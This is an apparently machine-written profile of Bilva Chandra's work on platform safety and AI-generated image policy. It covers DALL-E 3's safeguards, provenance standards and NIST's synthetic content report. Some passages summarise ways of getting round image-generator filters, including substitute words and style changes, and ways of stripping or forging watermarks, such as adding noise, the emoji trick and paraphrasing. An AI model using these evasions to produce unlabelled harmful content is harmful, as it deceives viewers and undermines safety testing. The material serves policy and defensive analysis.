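# The career of Bilva Chandra in online platform safety and AI policy

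## Education and early work at LinkedIn and OpenAI

Bilva Chandra works on online deception and the safety of AI systems that make images. She worked at LinkedIn and then at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the DALL-E image generator, before moving to the research organisation RAND and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary guidance. The main source for these posts is RAND's author note to her paper *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (2024). A more recent but undated speaker biography, the International Journalism Festival's *Bilva Chandra*, adds a fifth employer, Google DeepMind. Few of these posts have firm dates.

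| Employer | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Led work on disinformation, influence operations and election integrity | Not documented |
| OpenAI | Led product safety for DALL-E | Not documented; OpenAI credits her on DALL-E 3, which came out in September 2023 |
| RAND | Technology and Security Policy fellow | Start not documented; ended December 2023 |
| NIST | Senior AI policy adviser | Followed the RAND fellowship; exact start and end not documented |
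| Google DeepMind | Head of responsibility research for frontier multimodal models | Not documented |

Chandra very probably worked at LinkedIn before OpenAI, since both biographies list OpenAI first and seem to be in reverse chronological order. The one firm date for her time at NIST is November 2024, when the agency published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* with Chandra as first author. In her free time, she is also a fellow of the AI & Democracy Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes democratic ways of making decisions about AI.

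RAND lists an M.A. in security studies for Chandra but does not give the university, the year or her first degree. The field covers war, intelligence and the other ways states threaten one another, a natural background for the work she did next.

### LinkedIn

According to her RAND biography, Chandra led LinkedIn's efforts on disinformation, influence operations and election integrity. Her International Journalism Festival biography describes her as a member of the company's "cyber threat team", fighting "malicious nation-state actors". Neither biography links her to a particular election, country or takedown.

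The job is part of what companies call trust and safety, which involves setting rules against abuse, finding violations and acting on them. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Hybrid CoE (2021), a European centre that studies hybrid threats, extended the term to include fake accounts and pages that exist to manipulate people. This wider definition suits a site like LinkedIn, where members decide whom to trust partly by the employer and job title on a profile. A fake recruiter can therefore deceive people there without posting anything false about the news.

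An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often by a state and often using fake accounts, to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, though some writers use the term more loosely. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, observed that everyone tries to influence audiences, from fast-food chains with billboards to governments with polio vaccination drives, and asked how to tell acceptable efforts from harmful ones. One test it considered was whether the people behind an effort are open about it. This test is useful to trust and safety teams because a cluster of accounts secretly run by one operator can break a platform's rules whatever it posts, while deciding whether a political claim is false is slow and invites accusations of bias.

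This is why investigators spend so much time on accounts and behaviour, and why an influence operations specialist might work on a cyber threat team. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Online Operations Kill Chain* (2023) offered a single model for analysing and disrupting everything from influence operations to cybercrime. A kill chain, a concept cybersecurity borrowed from the military, breaks an attack into steps so that defenders can interrupt it at any of them. People running an influence operation have to obtain accounts and make them look real before they can persuade anybody, so a platform that detects the accounts at that stage doesn't have to judge the content.

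In February 2019 an engineer at Uber launched ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, a site that generated realistic portraits of people who did not exist, so fake profiles no longer needed stolen photographs. Chandra later cited the site as an early sign of trouble, with serious implications for scams and social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information or access.

Companies often take on extra employees and contractors for election work before a major vote and let people go afterward. The Integrity Institute's *Trust & Safety* describes the result as a loss of institutional knowledge. The technology industry's mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023 hit a field where this practice was already common.

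### OpenAI and the DALL-E credit

DALL-E turned written descriptions into pictures, which are a form of synthetic content. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined synthetic content as information that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* (2025). The definition also covers text, audio and video.

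According to RAND's author note, Chandra led "product safety efforts for DALL-E", but the note gives no version number. OpenAI's product page *DALL·E 3* lists her among eleven people under "Safety—primary", with six more in a secondary group. The page doesn't identify a leader, so the claim that she led the work relies on RAND's note. The two accounts are compatible, since product safety may well have been one part of a larger safety effort. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, does not name her, but its acknowledgements thank outside testers and Microsoft and omit OpenAI's own staff, so her absence is not evidence about her role.

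Chandra most likely worked on DALL-E 3 between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. When the model came out in September 2023, one of its developers wrote in the blog post *DALL-E 3* (2023) that the work had taken a little over a year, and Chandra had finished a RAND fellowship by that December. She may also have worked on DALL-E 2, though no source credits her with it. Users had already made over 3 million images with that model by May 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), while the company admitted up to 1,000 new users a week and improved its text filters.

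### How OpenAI tried to make DALL-E 3 safe

The safeguards below are OpenAI's, and its credits do not divide the work among the seventeen people on the two safety lists.

DALL-E 3 is a diffusion model. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it, so that it can later start from noise and a new caption and produce a new picture. What it can draw depends heavily on the images it was trained on, so OpenAI began by trying to filter out the most explicit sexual and violent images and some hate symbols. Compared with DALL-E 2, the company loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for the worst material. It did this because a strict sexual-content filter left the model biased against drawing women. Images of women made up a disproportionate share of what that filter removed, partly because collections of online images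 sexualise women and partly, OpenAI suspected, because the filter had learned biases of its own.

Even a perfect filter would not have prevented every harmful image. As Chandra argued after leaving the company, a model can combine what it learned from separate, harmless pictures into a harmful one. Developers cannot remove the harmless pictures without making the product worse.

The next safeguards dealt with the request. When a ChatGPT user asked for an image, the language model GPT-4 wrote the prompt for the image model. ChatGPT could refuse the request. Classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories, checked the conversation for violations of OpenAI's usage policy, and blocklists caught particular terms. ChatGPT also rewrote the remaining requests. It removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and, where the user had not specified what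 people looked like, added details such as race and gender. OpenAI introduced that last step because early versions drew people who were mostly white, young and female. The rewriting sometimes went wrong. In one example from the system card, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a scene about a palace of tiny potato kings.

Text checks can miss harmful images because they examine only words. OpenAI's testers found that innocuous-looking requests could still produce images the company wanted to block, and OpenAI took this as a reason to have several layers of checks. Another set of classifiers examined each finished image before the user saw it.

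OpenAI described one of these in detail, a detector for what it called "racy" images, meaning nudity and sexual content. The engineers first labelled their example images by whether the prompt was unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produce safe images, and the incorrect labels made the detector perform poorly. They corrected the labels with a Microsoft image-scoring service, after checking 1,024 images by hand to choose the cut-off score.

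A second difficulty was that some pictures were harmless except for one small area. The engineers therefore pasted pieces of racy images into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the picture, and trained the detector on the results. They also pasted harmless pieces into harmless pictures, since the detector might otherwise have learned to recognise pasting. On a set of 64 difficult images, all of which should have been flagged, the first version caught one (1.6%). The final version, which also examined three sections of each picture instead of just the centre, caught fifty (78.1%). The test was small, but the improvement is too large to be luck. On another test set, the rate of false alarms, in which the detector flags a legitimate picture, fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

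Instead of refusing a request when an image was flagged, the system could run the prompt again and use the detector to steer the model away from the content that had triggered it. OpenAI reported that unintended suggestive images then fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke them, but it did not give the earlier rate.

### Testing before release

OpenAI gave an early version to a small group of users and reviewed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 images showed public figures, sometimes when the request had not named one. Because OpenAI was worried about disinformation, it responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier to catch such images after generation.

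It then measured the effect with two sets of 500 prompts. When artificial prompts asked for public figures, the early version produced them in 2.5% of its images and the release version in none. The second set came from real users and had a high likelihood of producing public figures. About 0.7% of these prompts still did, while ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image system another 29.0%. The second test is more informative because real users' requests are less direct than machine-written ones.

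The company also brought in outside experts for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and thanked sixteen of them by name in the system card. The testers looked at weapons, disinformation, sexual content and bias. The model refused many requests for misleading photorealistic pictures or answered them unconvincingly, but the testers found ways around this and obtained realistic images of events that never happened, including political ones. The model was poor at forging official documents, for which other software still worked better. The testers saw little danger involving chemical and biological weapons, partly because the model's scientific drawings were wrong.

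OpenAI said that red teaming explores what a model can do and is not a full assessment of its risks. It also said that it had seen no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 for misinformation or disinformation over the previous year, but that more realistic images could change this.

About five months after the system card, Chandra published her reservations about this kind of protection. She considered classifiers better than keyword blocking, which she called "at best a piecemeal solution", but not foolproof. She argued that moderation tools were never built to understand context, and that a company that leaves most of its safety work to monitoring will let harmful images through. Her view deserves some weight because she had worked on the product, although OpenAI had already published the failures she cited.

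### Image safeguards by 2026

OpenAI has since moved on from DALL-E. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) introduced image generation inside the GPT-4o model as a far more capable approach that drew on safety lessons from the DALL-E series. The system described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) keeps the basic arrangement of 2023, checking the request and then the picture. However, a model that can reason about OpenAI's content policies now checks both the input text and images and the generated picture.

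OpenAI tested this system on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, the model made 3,112 pictures, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them (22.0%) broke the rules. The safeguards blocked 658 of those (96.1%). In the slower "thinking" mode, only 6.7% of pictures broke the rules, but the safeguards blocked a smaller share of them, 87.5%. In both modes, about 99% of pictures were either harmless or blocked. These figures depend on the grader being right, and they cannot be compared with the 2023 figures, which came from different prompts.

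The risk has clearly grown in one area, biology. Testers of DALL-E 3 had found its scientific errors reassuring, but Images 2.0 did not reliably make such errors. A bioweapons expert who reviewed its pictures found a limited number accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI responded by applying a special biological safety policy to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

The other large change concerns images that have already left the system. In 2023 OpenAI was experimenting with an internal tool to recognise DALL-E 3 images. It moved slowly because it had recently withdrawn a similar text detector that was not accurate enough, according to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*. By 2026 OpenAI was attaching provenance records, which show where a file came from and how it has changed, under the open standard of the Coalition for Content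 Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It also placed an invisible watermark in the image itself. The company concedes that no single method solves the problem.

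## RAND fellowship and papers on AI-generated images and disinformation

As a fellow at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, Chandra worked on how to respond to fake images that get past safeguards like OpenAI's. The centre studied how powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses change the threats countries face. The programme's listing, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, describes research mentored by RAND experts, usually for six months and sometimes for up to three years, though the terms may have been different in 2023. Chandra's fellowship ended in December 2023. In October 2025 the centre merged with RAND's Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, according to RAND.

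RAND published three papers by Chandra, all after she had left for NIST. She was the sole author of the first, on AI-generated images, which came out on March 13, 2024. She wrote the other two, on elections and on threats to reliable information, with RAND colleagues.

### Why filters were not enough

Chandra argued that no safeguard inside an image generator can stop every harmful picture, so policy should give people reliable information about where pictures come from. Even with filtered training data, a model trained on beach photographs and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine them into sexualised images of children. Users can get past keyword blocks with substitutes such as "red liquid" for blood, and testers got around DALL-E 3's refusals to produce disinformation by asking for a different style.

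Her best evidence concerns open models, which anyone can download and alter. After the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, a group named Unstable Diffusion used it with weaker safeguards to make pornography. The Stanford Internet Observatory later found hundreds of confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers commonly use to train image models. Changes OpenAI makes to its own product do not affect any of this. She also cites the fake picture of the Pentagon on fire that went viral in May 2023 as a failure of keyword blocking, but this example is weaker because she does not say which program made the picture or whether that program blocked any keywords.

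Open models are also a problem for her remedy, because someone who can remove a model's safety filter can also remove whatever labels its pictures. Chandra acknowledged this, but replied that records attached to trustworthy pictures would still help people decide what to believe. For that to work, most honest photographs would have to carry a record, because until they do, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

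### Watermarks, hashes, detectors and provenance

A watermark is a visible or hidden mark in the content itself. Chandra thought watermarks were useful but worried that people would remove them, too few companies would adopt them, and users would not understand them. She used the word loosely, counting metadata (information attached to a file) as a kind of invisible watermark and giving a digital signature as an example of a robust one. The distinction between metadata and watermarks matters because anyone can delete metadata without changing the picture, while a hidden pattern in the pixels can survive.

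Hashing turns a picture into a short code. A cryptographic hash changes if anything in the file changes, so it finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash stays much the same for pictures that look alike. Technology companies share hashes of confirmed child abuse images through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Hashing works well for these clear categories, but it does little against a new fake because somebody has to find and classify a picture first.

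Detection software estimates from the picture alone whether AI made it. The head of Reality Defender, which sells such software, argued that it is stronger than watermarks or provenance because it needs no cooperation from the picture's maker. Chandra doubted its accuracy. She cited a test by the investigative outlet Bellingcat in which a detector called AI or Not did well except on AI images that were both photorealistic and compressed. This is a serious exception because social media platforms generally compress every upload. Even an accurate detector gives only a probability, and the user still has to decide what to do with it. Her doubts have held up so far. In August 2026, the online publication Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

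Chandra preferred provenance, a method that starts when someone makes the picture. Under the C2PA standard, a camera, image generator or editing program attaches a record called a manifest. The manifest contains assertions about the file, such as who made it, when and how, and a cryptographic hash of the content. The program signs the manifest with the type of digital certificate that secures websites, because C2PA (2025) chose to build on existing standards where it could.

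Anyone with the right software can then check the record. The software recalculates the hash to see whether the content has changed, checks the signature and, according to C2PA, looks for the signer on one or more lists of trusted signers. If these checks pass, the viewer knows that a recognised signer vouched for these statements about this exact file. The statements could still be false, and a photograph with a valid record could show a staged scene.

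Chandra favoured provenance because it records where a picture came from without having to prove it real or fake, which avoids the endless contest between forgers and detectors. She wanted it used alongside the other methods. Not all specialists agree with her. At a May 2025 meeting in Washington, experts disagreed about provenance standards and about how much privacy to give up for transparency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy*.

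### What happens to the record as an image travels

Chandra gave the example of an image made in a tool that uses C2PA and then edited in one that doesn't. She also noted that most social media platforms strip metadata from uploads.

| Step | What happens to the record | What a viewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A generator that uses C2PA makes the image | The generator attaches a signed record | Which tool made the image, and that nobody has changed it since |
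| Someone adds the crowd in a program that does not use C2PA | The program deletes the record, or keeps it although it no longer matches the picture | Nothing, or where the original came from and that something has changed |
| A platform strips the metadata | Any surviving record disappears | Nothing from the file, though the platform may have read the record first and added a label |

Chandra described only the milder result of the second step, in which the record still shows the image's origin but not the later edit. Software that does not recognise the record may well delete it, according to ImgKey's *How Content Credentials work*. If the record survives, a proper check will show that the image no longer matches it, but not that the crowd was added. A viewer who reads the record without checking it could think the crowd was in the original. An editor that supports C2PA would give the new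 file a second record that points back to the first.

Platforms strip metadata largely for privacy, since a photograph's metadata can reveal where someone took it. According to the technology site TechYes, OpenAI still warned on its help page in 2026 that most platforms did this and that taking a screenshot could also remove the record of an image's origin. It added that an image without that record might or might not have come from ChatGPT.

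The information can be recovered if a company has also stored a record outside the file, in a repository, which C2PA allows. A hidden watermark or a perceptual hash can then link a stripped picture to its record. This usually works after compression or a small crop but not after heavy editing, according to ImgKey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings*. Someone still has to search for the record, and most people scrolling through a feed will not.

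### Her four proposals

The White House had secured voluntary promises on provenance and watermarking from AI companies in July 2023. Chandra thought that without common standards and regulation of social media, such efforts would be "a toothless endeavor".

She wanted NIST to lead the development of American standards for both methods. The agency does not issue standards on its own, but it brings together the organisations that do. Companies could test draft standards with NIST in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial, and Congress could then write the finished versions into law. By the time the paper came out, Chandra worked at NIST, so she was recommending a larger role for her own employer. RAND disclosed the new job and said that she had written the paper during her fellowship, though some of its web references are dated February 2024, two months after she left.

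She also asked the Commerce Department to set up a working group of government, companies and civil society. Companies were already building detectors and forming coalitions, and she feared that each side would work alone.

Her third proposal concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In November 2023, the FTC had approved a ten-year authority to issue legally binding demands for documents and testimony in investigations of AI products. Chandra wanted it to use this power on the makers of harmful image generators, and to impose costs on companies that profit from nonconsensual AI pornography.

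Finally, she wanted Congress to regulate social media. Very large platforms would have to show users provenance information and report twice a year on how many harmful AI images had spread, how many they had removed and how many users had engaged with AI disinformation. She also supported two bills: the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give vetted researchers access to platforms' data, and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, which would require risk assessments. She called them "existing" regulation, but neither was law, and the 2022 bill she cited for the second had lapsed when that Congress ended.

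The reporting rule has a practical flaw because a platform can count only the AI images it recognises, and Chandra's own account of detectors suggests that it would miss many. The platform with the worst detection could therefore appear to have the fewest AI images.

### The limits she conceded

Provenance is most useful when nearly everyone adopts it, but Chandra also wanted it to be opt-in, to protect users' privacy. She warned that repressive governments could use provenance rules to force journalists to identify themselves, and that a program could require sensitive information before signing a picture. The C2PA coalition responds in *Due Diligence Actions* that its standard requires no sensitive information and permits anonymous signing and the removal of details. These provisions address accidental disclosure but are less help to a journalist whose government requires disclosure.

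Cost is another obstacle. Smaller media companies, particularly in the Global South, may not be able to afford to build C2PA into their products. Her reply on open models has a drawback, because these outlets would suffer if viewers learned to distrust pictures without records.

Her most important concession is that victims of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent, need legal recourse against the people who make and spread it, as well as provenance. Provenance might help them show that a picture is fake. Rochman (2025) cites 2023 research estimating that as many as 98% of deepfake videos online were sexually explicit. Some of these were presumably consensual, but provenance still seems least useful against what may be the most common harmful use of deepfakes.

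### The papers with RAND colleagues

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses* (Helmus and Chandra, 2024) takes a broader and more cautious approach. Todd Helmus, a behavioural scientist at RAND, had reviewed Chandra's image paper. He and Chandra start from "truth decay", RAND's name for the declining role of facts and analysis in public life, and warn that generative AI could spread falsehoods, strengthen dangerous groups and undermine elections. They survey policies including content moderation, provenance, media literacy and legal measures against nonconsensual deepfakes.

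They say they avoid specific recommendations and try to summarise the strengths and limits of the main proposals, although RAND's abstract oddly promises "tangible and detailed" solutions. The image paper, by contrast, repeatedly states what the government "must" do, probably because it is an argument rather than an overview. Chandra's move to NIST cannot explain the difference, since both papers appeared after the move.

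The remaining paper, *The 2024 U.S. Election, Trust, and Technology* (Posard, Helmus and colleagues, 2024), was for the Department of Homeland Security. It warned of a "perfect storm" in which attacks on voting systems, election workers and public confidence reinforce one another. In one of its fictional scenarios, Russian agents add forged emails to a batch of stolen ones and use ChatGPT to write posts about them. Iranian hackers then delete voters from the rolls. On election day, real voters find their names missing, which seems to confirm the false story.

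The paper recommended warning the public about such campaigns, giving state and local officials more support, and rehearsing scenarios like this one. Its evidence on AI came mostly from tests of what the tools would produce. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ChatGPT for 100 false narratives and got 80, and a later version based on GPT-4 produced all 100. Another company, Logically, found that DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion accepted over 85% of its prompts for fake evidence, including pictures of people stuffing ballot boxes. These tests showed that fakes were easy to make, but did not measure whether they would change anyone's vote.

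### Elections since the papers

Posard and colleagues expected that AI disinformation would "almost certainly" reach the 2024 election. They did not present their scenarios as predictions, but they anticipated the conditions for a perfect storm, which did not occur. According to Stanford Report (2025), participants at a Hoover Institution meeting on elections agreed that voters had a generally smooth experience with few systemic failures, though public trust remained a concern.

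Before the US election, Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* concluded that the technology had affected public information less than first expected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* goes further, arguing that other influences on voters outweigh AI content and that alarm about AI could reduce trust in democracy. The second point is a difficulty for a paper concerned mainly with public confidence.

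The campaign group Issue One disagrees. Its *Flood the Gap* (2024) says that the fears largely came true, and cites Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to amplify false stories about noncitizen voting and ballot drop boxes. Those efforts were real influence operations, but people told such stories long before generative AI, and the examples do not show that AI made them more effective. The sceptics have the better case about 2024, but the election was an incomplete test. Donald Trump, who had disputed his defeat in 2020, won, so there was no long fight over the result that could have shown what AI fakes would do in one.

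### Labels on social media

Two audits of platforms that had promised to label AI content provide the most direct test of Chandra's case for common standards. In October 2025, Indicator reported that it had published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and that the platforms had labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label images made with their own generators.

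The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026 and covered more than 200 new images and videos. Pinterest and Chandra's former employer, LinkedIn, each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that did not improve.

These were easy cases, with mainstream tools and an uploader who was not trying to hide anything. Part of the trouble was the lack of a common format, which Chandra had warned about. According to *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, Meta's generator marked its pictures with a different kind of metadata, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms' reluctance to disclose provenance data was also a problem. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator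 that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal use.

TikTok says it has labelled over 3 billion AI videos, according to Makeinfluence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)* (2026). That figure is of little use in judging how well the labels work without the number of AI videos TikTok missed. The audits support Chandra's doubts about voluntary promises and show that provenance was far from giving viewers the reliable information she had in mind.

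### Changes in the law

Lawmakers, mostly outside Congress, have since imposed some of the requirements she wanted. In March 2026 Indicator listed California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places where labelling rules had been approved or were about to take effect. California amended its AI Transparency Act in October 2025 so that, from January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. That rule addresses the last step of her example, at least for images whose provenance data survives editing.

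Congress did act on NCII. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal rule. This gives the agency a role in fighting the abuse, as Chandra had hoped, but she had proposed that it investigate image generators. The act covers publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making one. New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* lists the failure to ban creation among the weaknesses of laws in this area.

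## Government work on AI policy

After her RAND fellowship ended in December 2023, Chandra became a senior AI policy adviser at NIST, the agency she had wanted to lead American standards for provenance and watermarks. According to her International Journalism Festival biography, she led the synthetic media workstream at NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris had announced in November 2023. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, but this one is consistent with the public record. The institute made synthetic content a priority, and Chandra's name comes first in the author list of NIST's main report on the subject. No source gives the date she left.

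No reliable source places Chandra at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and is separate from NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Staff sometimes move between the two. Kamie Roberts, one of Chandra's co-authors at NIST, had earlier spent six years on loan to OSTP, according to NIST's *Kamie Roberts*. Neither of Chandra's biographies mentions a similar assignment.

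### From executive order to final report

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, gave NIST several tasks. The agency asked the public for information that December and accepted replies until February 2024, according to NIST's timeline (2024). In March, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of NIST's AI safety institute, described synthetic content as one of the institute's main concerns, as reported in Nextgov's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024).

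On April 29, 2024, NIST published four drafts, including *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4). The public had until June 2 to comment. NIST lists almost fifty submissions on this draft. They came from companies such as Adobe and Lockheed Martin, campaign groups, researchers, and RAND, which Chandra had left a few months earlier.

Chandra and her co-authors say that the final version reflects public feedback, but they do not explain which comments led to which changes. The C2PA coalition commented on May 31. The final text describes the coalition's standard at length, but also notes outside experts' concerns about its security and complexity and suggests more independent testing. Thorn, which develops technology against child sexual abuse, commented on May 16. The final text has a long section on that subject, but the plan for the April draft already covered prevention,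 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content (NIST AI 100-4)*. The final text deals with both groups' concerns, but this does not show that either comment changed it.

NIST published the final version of NIST AI 100-4 on November 20, 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, first met in San Francisco the same day, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*. For the meeting, NIST announced more than $11 million in global commitments to fund research on synthetic content. A month earlier, the US AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* had asked for research on the risks that NIST AI 100-4 described.

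NIST's records differ on who wrote the report. One lists Chandra, Jesse Dunietz and Kathleen Roberts, while another adds Yooyoung Lee, Peter Fontana and George Awad. The report itself has no author line, but it acknowledges ten NIST staff and guest researchers for comments and contributions, listing Chandra first. She was clearly a leading contributor, but these lists don't show which parts she wrote.

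### Testing watermarks

Chandra and colleagues recommend testing how often a detector finds a watermark in unwatermarked content, whether the watermark survives ordinary edits and deliberate attacks, and how much it lowers the content's quality. People can rate the quality, or software can compare watermarked and unwatermarked versions.

These aims conflict. A watermark can change only so much of a picture before people notice. Repeating information across the picture makes it harder to erase but leaves less room for other information, such as the name of the model. Larger changes make more room but damage the picture more visibly.

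Researchers had found ways to remove most of the watermarks then in use. They can add noise to an image to destroy the mark, then use software to clean up the picture. They have proved that this works against any watermark that changes an image's pixels only slightly. The proof does not cover watermarks that shape the picture from the start of generation, but researchers have removed some of those too when they had enough access to the detector or enough marked images.

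Text is harder to watermark because it has less room to hide a signal. Many text watermarks adjust a model's choice of each word according to the words just before it. A user can defeat these by asking the model to scatter emojis through its answer and then deleting the emojis. The detector finds nothing because the remaining words no longer follow the text that set the pattern. Paraphrasing with a second model also works, mainly on short texts. Repeated paraphrasing cut detection to 20% for passages of about 225 words, but in practical tests paraphrasing had only a slight effect on texts longer than about 400 words.

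Testers also need to try forging the watermark. In one experiment, attackers used their own unmarked model to write text that detectors attributed to someone else's watermarked model 80% of the time. An attacker can also insert a few offensive words into genuine watermarked text, and it will still appear to come from the original model.

### Testing provenance records and detectors

Software can easily find a provenance record if the file has one, so testing has to establish whether the record is accurate and whether it helps anyone. C2PA's standard had undergone little such testing. The coalition had conducted the main evaluation itself, and it considered how the standard might harm people, for example by exposing private information. Chandra and her co-authors wanted studies of the standard's benefits, which that evaluation did not measure.

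The NIST report's survey of the research gives a good reason for this. In one study, people trusted content less when its provenance record was incomplete or false than when they saw no record, even if the content was honest. If that reaction is common, flawed records could be worse than none. In her RAND paper, Chandra had written that public trust in images "can only be improved" by making provenance information easier to get. The NIST report is rightly more cautious, since many records are lost when content is edited and uploaded.

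Researchers usually test a detector by giving it a set of real and AI-made items and comparing its answers with the correct labels. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI-made item a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Neither measure shows how many people the detector would wrongly flag, so some researchers fix the false alarm rate at a low level and measure how many fakes the detector still catches.

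Chandra and her co-authors ask whether a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate is good enough, and answer that it depends on the use. If such a detector checked 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it would flag 80 of the AI-written essays and 99 honest ones. It might help an analyst decide what to examine first, but a school that punished every flagged student would punish more honest students than cheats.

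Test results also depend on the material used, because detectors do best on content from the generators they were trained on. In practice, nobody may know which generator made a picture. With unfamiliar generators, image detectors were right 61% to 70% of the time in one study cited in the report, and 50% (the same as chance) to 62% in another. The report recommends testing on new generators, on compressed and deliberately altered files, and across different languages and cultures. Even then, a detector may do well only because the testers did not try the right attack.

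### Preventing sexual abuse images

The report has a separate section on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and NCII, which cause harm whether or not anyone believes the images are real. It covers safeguards at every stage, from training data to images already in circulation.

| Safeguard | How it could help | A difficulty the report raises |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keeps abusive images away from the model | The model may still combine harmless pictures into abusive ones |
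| Filtering prompts | Blocks requests for abusive images | Users find substitute words, and blocklists stop some innocent requests |
| Filtering finished images | Stops an abusive image before the user receives it | Developers publish little about how their filters work |
| Sharing hashes of confirmed images | Helps platforms recognise copies | AI can reconstruct pictures from some perceptual hashes, which could expose victims |
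| Adding provenance data | Helps investigators separate AI images from photographs of real victims | Offenders can remove it, or label real abuse as AI-generated |
| Red teaming | Finds weaknesses before release | Testers may break the law if they produce CSAM |

NCII is especially hard for software to recognise because a classifier can learn to detect nudity but not whether the person consented. Someone might also agree to an image being made but not shared. Databases of NCII hashes therefore rely mainly on victims to identify the images, and the report calls for research on ways to take this burden off them.

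The law makes it difficult to test whether a model can produce CSAM. A developer whose test produces it may have committed a crime, and companies have no legal immunity for such tests. The report suggests an indirect method. If a model can make both adult sexual images and realistic pictures of children, and combines other ideas well, it can probably combine these two. Chandra had used the same reasoning at RAND to argue against data filters. The method might let developers assess a model without making anything illegal, though researchers do not yet know how reliable it is.

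According to the report, there is little evidence on whether provenance labels reduce the harm from these images. A clearly labelled fake still humiliates the person in it. The section also states that sharing hashes "will prevent all harms" from AI-made CSAM and NCII. This is a mistake, because the rest of the sentence makes sense only if "will" is read as "will not".

### Why the report set no standards

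At RAND, Chandra had called for "concrete and enforceable standards", but the NIST report contains none. It describes voluntary methods, mostly omits regulation, and sets no minimum performance level for watermarks or detectors. It is more precise than her RAND paper in one respect, since it distinguishes watermarks from metadata.

Chandra had suggested that NIST propose standards for Congress to adopt, but the state of the technology gave NIST good reason not to. According to the report, researchers had not fully examined how well many of the methods work, and most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. Audio and video watermarks had received much less study than image watermarks. Experts did not agree on how to design labels, and detectors struggled with content that was only partly synthetic.

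Open models were also still a problem, since users can usually turn off a watermark by changing only the surrounding code. The report recommends research on building the watermark into the model. Developers did not know how to make a permanent watermark in 2024, so they could not have met a legal requirement for one.

Congress could still have required large platforms to keep and display the provenance data they receive, as California later did, without waiting for a permanent watermark. A legislator could have learned from the NIST report why such a rule would be incomplete, but not what it should require. Chandra's RAND paper is more useful on the rule's content, although the NIST report has much better evidence.

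### NIST after the change of administration

Much of NIST's new AI work came from Biden's order. Donald Trump had promised to repeal it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, and did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and two months after NIST's report on synthetic content came out. The repeal had little direct effect on the report, which was already finished and had never been binding, but it ended the order that had assigned the subject to NIST.

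On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced changes to the AI Safety Institute, according to Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23. The next day, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said that NIST needed "to go back to basics" on standards and move away from safety evaluation, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. Chandra had also wanted NIST to concentrate on standards, but she wanted those standards to protect the public from harmful images and to become law.

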